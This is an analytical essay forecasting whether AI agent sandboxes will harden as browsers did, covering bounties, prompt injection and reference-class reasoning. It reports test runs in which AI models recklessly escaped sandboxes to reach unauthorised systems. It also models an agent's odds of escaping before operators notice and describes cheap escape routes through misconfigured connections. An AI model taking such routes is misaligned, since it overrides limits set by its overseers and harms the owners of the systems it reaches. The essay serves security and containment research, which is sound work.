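How people look for failures affects which kind they find. Bounties and contests reward new software flaws, so their results are almost all previously unknown flaws and leave out configuration mistakes. The incidents that companies disclosed come mostly from hacking tests, in which testers tell a model to break into something and run it without its usual safeguards. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 test runs led to unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. The rate could be far lower for an agent that does office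 work, or higher for one that starts with broader access.

The Claude models in Anthropic's tests didn't need to look for a flaw in the sandbox, because they already had internet access. Their success therefore doesn't show whether the other barriers would have held. If operators correct the settings that leave such routes open, a larger share of the remaining escapes will involve unknown flaws, even if the software is no weaker than before.

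The public also depends heavily on what companies choose to look for and publish. Three days after OpenAI's first statement, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported growing calls for a fuller account. OpenAI published its technical report about a month later. Anthropic began its review only after OpenAI's disclosure. It first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, which also set them apart from OpenAI's incidents. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had been reckless too, and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed.

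A company can miss an incident even when it is searching for one. Anthropic's first search missed its fourth incident, from January 2026, because it did not cover the relevant records. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records, used Claude to examine 9.2 million of them more closely, and found no further cases of similar severity. The first two victims that Anthropic reached had not noticed the intrusions. A business that runs a coding agent on its employees' laptops is unlikely to search its records so thoroughly, if it keeps them at all, so an escape could easily go unrecorded.

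## Do the conditions that hardened browsers hold for AI agents?

Some of these conditions hold, depending on who runs the agent. A large AI company that hosts an agent has a big security team and can update the agent centrally, as browser makers do. Agents that businesses assemble from several companies' products mostly lack these advantages. Neither kind has a settled rule about what the confined program may do, which browsers have had for years. The forecast therefore depends as much on how companies deploy agents as on how good their sandboxes are.

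### Forecasting from similar cases

Someone who expects agent containment to harden because browsers did is using reference-class forecasting. The forecaster picks a class of similar past cases, finds out how they ended, and predicts the new case's outcome by placing it among them. *From Nobel Prize to project management* contrasts this "outside view" with the usual inside view, which starts from the details of the case. The method grew out of the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on decisions under uncertainty, and in 2005 the American Planning Association recommended that planners use it to supplement their ordinary forecasts.

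The answer depends heavily on which reference class we choose. *Reference class forecasting*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the example of estimating how long a psychology textbook will take to write, where the forecaster could look at all books, all textbooks or only psychology textbooks. People call arguments over this choice "reference class tennis".

A poorly matched reference class can give a misleading forecast even when its record is accurate. Suppose 12 of 20 kinds of security barrier hardened over ten years of skilled attacks, which suggests a 60 per cent chance for a new one. Suppose also that makers updated ten of the barriers automatically and nine of those hardened, while customers had to update the other ten and only three of those hardened. The better estimate for a new barrier that customers must update is then 30 per cent.

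Browsers are a flawed reference class for two reasons. They come to mind partly because they hardened, and a forecaster who picks a class for its outcome has assumed the answer. The main browsers also use similar defences, so they are closer to one case than to several. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advised using more than one class and thinking further if they disagree.

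### Six conditions

Six conditions plausibly helped to harden browsers. The table judges how far each holds for agents, mostly on evidence from 2025 and 2026.

| Condition | Browsers | Agents hosted by a large AI company | Agents that customers assemble or run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few makers with large security teams | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automatic updates | Yes | Yes | Often not |
| Stable definition of what is allowed | Yes | No | Only for narrow tasks |
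| Steady outside attack | Yes | Yes | Little documented testing |
| Standing rewards | Yes | Yes, but often small | Patchy |
| Maker's loss when security fails | Yes | Yes | Customer bears much of it |

### Makers and updates

Google, Apple and Mozilla develop the engines inside nearly all browsers, and they can assign many people to security work at once. More than 100 people contributed code to Firefox's recent AI-assisted security fixes, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026).

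The models inside agents come from a similarly small group of companies. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, almost all of which relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. But 13 of the 30 were business platforms, many of which let customers build their own agents. In such a product, the model's developer, the platform's operator, the customer and the makers of connected tools each control a part, so a large security team at one of them can't fix the others' mistakes.

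Chrome has downloaded its updates silently since 2008, and its two-week release cycle began in September 2026, according to Google's *Fresher features, faster fixes*. A company that hosts an agent can update it at least as fast, because the software runs on the company's own machines. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how the company trained an automated attacker to hijack the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI then retrained the agent to resist the attacks that the automated attacker had found and gave the new version to every user.

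Customers who run an agent tool themselves may never hear about a fix. The researcher Aonan Guan hijacked agents that work inside software projects, made by Anthropic, Google and Microsoft's GitHub, and obtained secret keys in each case. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* reports that none of the companies published an advisory, so people still using older versions had no warning. Even a perfect update system would not correct settings that a customer had got wrong.

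### What the confined program may do

A web page may run code and draw on the screen, but it may not read the user's files or another site's data without permission. This rule is much the same for every page, so browser makers can recognise a violation and build a barrier against it.

An agent has no such fixed rule. Sending someone a tax document may be what the user asked for, or hidden instructions may have hijacked the agent, which is called prompt injection. David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that current language models have no inherent way to separate instructions from data. They predict the next piece of text from all the text so far.

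David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, in which attackers slip commands into the queries that a website sends to its database. SQL injection attacks date from the 1990s and peaked around 2010. Developers could stop them for good by keeping commands and data apart, and after a decade of breaches the attacks became rare. He thinks that prompt injection may never have a complete fix. OpenAI, which sells browsing agents, agrees that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

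The missing rule weakens permission systems much more than virtual machines. A permission system has to allow or block actions according to what the user wants, whereas a virtual machine has to keep the agent from controlling the host whatever its task is. The record of browsers is therefore a better guide to virtual machines than to permissions. It may also be a useful guide to agents with narrow jobs, such as updating one company's customer records, because their developers can list in advance what the agents need to do.

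### Outside attack, rewards and the maker's loss

Outside researchers keep testing browsers even though the makers now find most flaws themselves. Mozilla fixed 423 bugs in April 2026. Outsiders had reported 41 of them, which is more than the 20 to 30 bugs Mozilla fixed from all sources in a typical month of 2025.

Large AI companies attract similar attention. At a live hacking event in Tokyo in April 2025, researchers filed more than 70 reports on Google's AI products and earned over $400,000, according to Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. Other agents have had less documented testing. Staufer and colleagues found no public information about third-party tests for 23 of the 30 agents they studied, although eight had known incidents or reported security concerns. Attackers may be probing these products constantly, but this makes a product harder to break only if its maker learns what they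 found.

Google has paid for reports of flaws since 2010. SecurityWeek's *Google Paid Out $17 Million in Bug Bounty Rewards in 2025* puts the total at $81.6 million, including more than $3.7 million for Chrome in 2025. Google had paid only a little over $430,000 for all AI-related issues when it announced a separate AI programme in *How we're securing the AI frontier*.

Many AI companies offer less. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. It found that 40 per cent ran a bounty programme, but only 33 companies had published what they would pay for AI flaws. Thirty-six per cent had no public channel for reporting a flaw, though among model developers the figure was just 8 per cent. The companies also disagreed about what counts as a flaw. Of the 14 policies that mentioned prompt injection,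 ten accepted reports of it and four excluded them.

The known payments for hijacking agents are small. Anthropic paid Guan $100 for a flaw it rated 9.4 out of 10 for severity, and GitHub paid $500. A skilled researcher who could earn $250,000 for a Chrome exploit chain has little financial reason to spend months hijacking agents. Rewards may be improving, since Digital Applied reports that OpenAI opened a bounty programme in March 2026 that covers ChatGPT agent and its other agent products.

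A maker also needs a reason to spend money on security. In 2012 the security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Vulnerabilities Market and the Future of Security*, argued that software companies design their products more securely because it costs less than the bad press and repairs after someone publishes a flaw. If *S* is the cost of secure design, *q* the chance that a failure becomes public, and *B* and *F* the costs of bad press and a fix, the company has a financial reason to invest when:

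*S* < *q* × (*B* + *F*)

Suppose secure design costs $1 million and a public failure would cost $5 million. If the chance of publicity is 50 per cent, the expected loss is $2.5 million and the investment pays. At 10 per cent, the expected loss is $500,000 and it doesn't. Schneier worried that secret exploit sales would lower the chance of publicity. Fixing agent flaws without an advisory also lowers it.

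Public failures do hurt large AI companies, as the delays to their research after the 2026 escapes show. Platforms that let customers choose the safeguards have less incentive to prevent failures, because a failure can look like the customer's mistake. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Two sandbox escapes, one coalition, and 622 patches* summarises an event at which panellists agreed that oversight, the pace of patching and policy incentives may be weaker links than the models themselves.

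### What the attacker needs

Price lists reflect the needs of a spyware buyer, and an agent that tries to leave its sandbox has different ones.

| Need | Spyware buyer | Agent acting on its own |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Outside the device | Inside the barrier |
| Means of payment | Money | Computing time its operator supplies |
| Reliability | Nearly every attempt must work | One success in many attempts may do |
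| Secrecy | For as long as access lasts | Perhaps only until it gets out |
| Length of access | Often months or years | Possibly minutes |

An exploit that works once in 50 attempts is almost worthless to a spyware buyer, because the 49 failures would probably alert the target. If each attempt costs an agent $20 of computing time, a success costs it $1,000 on average. Much of a high list price pays for engineering that the agent doesn't need, so the list price probably overstates the agent's cost.

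On the other hand, the operator can watch the agent and switch it off. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt succeeds and *d* the chance that the operator notices a failed attempt and stops the agent. If the agent keeps trying, its chance of getting out before the operator stops it is:

*P* = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *d*)

| Chance that the operator notices a failed attempt | Chance that the agent gets out (*p* = 2%) |
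|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 1% | 67% |
| 10% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% |

Browser makers have no equivalent advantage, because a spyware firm can practise unobserved on its own phones. Better monitoring could therefore make AI agent containment much stronger without changing the price of any exploit. The formula applies only to attempts on the live barrier, and it holds only if operators act on what they notice, which OpenAI was slow to do in 2026.

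### The weakest route

As with a company's network, breaking an agent's containment costs only as much as the cheapest route. Suppose breaking the virtual machine around an agent costs $2 million, but finding a configuration error that leads to the same data costs $500. If the developer improves the virtual machine until breaking it costs $5 million, breaking the agent's containment still costs $500.

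Each service an agent connects to can add another cheap route out of containment. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can reach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's July escape that any agent that takes over a permitted service can reach everything that service can.

If each connection has a 5 per cent chance of containing a $500 mistake, an agent with ten connections has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one. If the developer then halves the error rate to 2.5 per cent but doubles the number of connections to 20, the chance is still about 40 per cent, because the added connections offset the lower error rate.

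Agents do tend to have many connections. Staufer and colleagues found that 20 of the 30 agents they studied supported the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for attaching outside tools. The Next Web cites an audit of nearly 4,000 agent add-ons on one marketplace that found at least one security flaw in more than a third of them and a critical flaw in 13.4 per cent. Not every flaw is a way out of a sandbox, but 5 per cent may not be a pessimistic guess.

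### The case for hardening

Agent developers can start with a mature barrier, the virtual machine, which attackers have been testing for well over a decade. Central hosting also helps, because the provider can fix every copy at once and watch for failed attacks. OpenAI's automated attacker can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see.

AI may help defenders more than attackers. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* says browser makers used to aim only to make exploits so expensive that only attackers with practically unlimited budgets could afford them. Mozilla now thinks it can find all the flaws, because "the defects are finite". Its test records also show that an earlier change to Firefox's design defeated AI models that repeatedly tried a kind of escape human researchers had used before. Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*,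 agrees that the technology favours defenders if they can fix flaws and deliver the fixes quickly. A company that hosts its own agents is well placed to do both.

Each of these advantages has limits. Even the mature barrier can have an unknown flaw that many providers share, as Vercel's bounty showed. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for only nine of 30 agents. The others may have undocumented ones, but customers can't count on that.

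AI is also less dependable at repairing flaws than at finding them. Pixee's *The Sandbox Leaked and the Human Waved It Through*, a security vendor's newsletter, cites a test by the software company 1Password in which only 26 per cent of 6,080 AI-written patches cleanly fixed the flaw. AI-assisted repair can still work for a company like Google, whose system produces several candidate fixes, uses another agent to choose among them and leaves the final review to a developer. A small company without those reviewers would have more trouble.

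Retraining a model is even less certain to improve security. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may contain the same attack thousands of times, so its size is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from it. More training therefore doesn't always improve security, though the finding doesn't rule out OpenAI's approach, which looks for new kinds of attack.

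### The case for brittleness

Agents need access to be useful. A browser can stop a page from reading the user's email, but an agent that answers email has to read it. Asking the user to approve risky actions is a weak safeguard. Pixee cites a study of 40,000 runs in which people approved a third of the malicious commands. Companies are also adding access quickly. Of the 30 agents in the index, 24 launched or gained major agent features in 2024 and 2025. Mozilla warns that AI-written code could become too complex for people to understand, in which case flaws might multiply as fast as anyone could find them.

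Developers can limit access by design, however. David C recommends that a model should have no more rights than the party whose material it is reading. An agent would then lose its access to sensitive tools while it reads a stranger's email. EconoTimes' *Multi-CaMeL Records 0% Attack Success in AI Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that a design-level defence stopped every attack in one test. In a separate test, the agents' task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower with this defence than with safeguards applied to each agent individually. Companies might well accept such a small loss, but a determined attacker who can study the defence is harder to stop than the attacks in a benchmark.

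Chrome has frequent releases and many outside components, so neither prevents hardening by itself. But Google chooses and tests those components and ships new versions itself, whereas an agent's connected services usually belong to other companies, which can change them without asking.

### Other reference classes

Four other classes resemble agents in at least one important way.

| Reference class | Resemblance to agents | Record | Forecast it suggests |
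|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud virtual machines | Same barrier, central operator | Advertised escape price rose tenfold from 2015 to 2019, then stayed flat to 2024 | Hardening, then a plateau |
| Browser plug-ins such as Flash | Add-on software with wide access | Flash exploits sold for about $40,000 in 2013–2015; Adobe ended support in 2020 | Brittle until removed |
| Office network devices | Many makers, valuable access, customers install updates | Attackers use them heavily, and exploits are cheap | Brittle |
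| Websites open to SQL injection | Mixed data and instructions | Attacks peaked around 2010, now rare | Hardening after a long delay |

The sandbox of a hosted agent most resembles a cloud virtual machine, while an agent that a business configures and maintains itself is more like an office network device. Zero-day attacks on business technology, which includes those devices, reached a record in 2025, while attacks on browsers fell to their lowest level, according to ITPro's *Organizations hit by 90 zero-day vulnerabilities last year*. Google expects attackers to keep moving to other targets as browsers and phones get harder to exploit, and agents with wide access to company data would be an obvious choice.

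Browsers became safer partly by dropping the Flash plug-in once web pages could do the same things without it. Companies can't do the same with an agent's access to email and files, because that access is the reason to have the agent.

The classes that hardened had a reliable fix and someone able to deliver it. Browser makers and cloud providers install their own updates, and website developers had a complete fix for SQL injection. Office network devices have no one able to deliver fixes this way, and no reliable fix for prompt injection exists so far. Five hand-picked classes can't prove that these two factors decide whether a class hardens, but they give a reason to make the forecast depend on them.

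### Three conditional forecasts

If most agents move to a few hosted platforms that give them narrow access by default, containment will probably harden. This will likely take years, as it did for Chrome, although AI-assisted repair could speed it up.

If virtual machines keep improving while customers keep granting wide access and adding connections, the price of an escape will rise but the cost to break will stay low. Containment would then be brittle even though the virtual machines are strong. This forecast fits the evidence from 2025 and 2026 best, because companies are adding connections quickly and most known incidents involved wrong settings or granted access.

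If AI finds and exploits flaws in virtual machines faster than their makers can remove them, even a carefully configured agent will become cheap to break. Central hosting would also lose much of its advantage, because the best-run platforms rely most on the virtual machine. Whether this happens depends on whether the flaws will run out, which is unsettled.

| Sign to watch | Hardening | Strong walls, cheap ways round | Cheap to break everywhere |
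|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for virtual machine escapes | Rise, with few claims | Rise, with few claims | Many claims, so payers cut or suspend them |
| Main cause of disclosed escapes | A few unknown flaws | Wrong settings and excess access | Unknown flaws in virtual machines |
| Agents with documented sandboxing (9 of 30 in 2025) | Most | Some | Many, with little effect |
| Computing time a test agent needs to get out | Rises even with newer models | Low with loose settings, high otherwise | Falls whatever the settings |
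| Delivery of fixes | To all customers within days | Fast only for hosted agents | Often after attacks begin |

The first two forecasts both predict expensive virtual machine escapes, so rewards alone cannot distinguish them. If companies publish the causes of incidents, those can. The number of incidents is less useful because it could rise under any of the three forecasts just because companies started searching their records more carefully.
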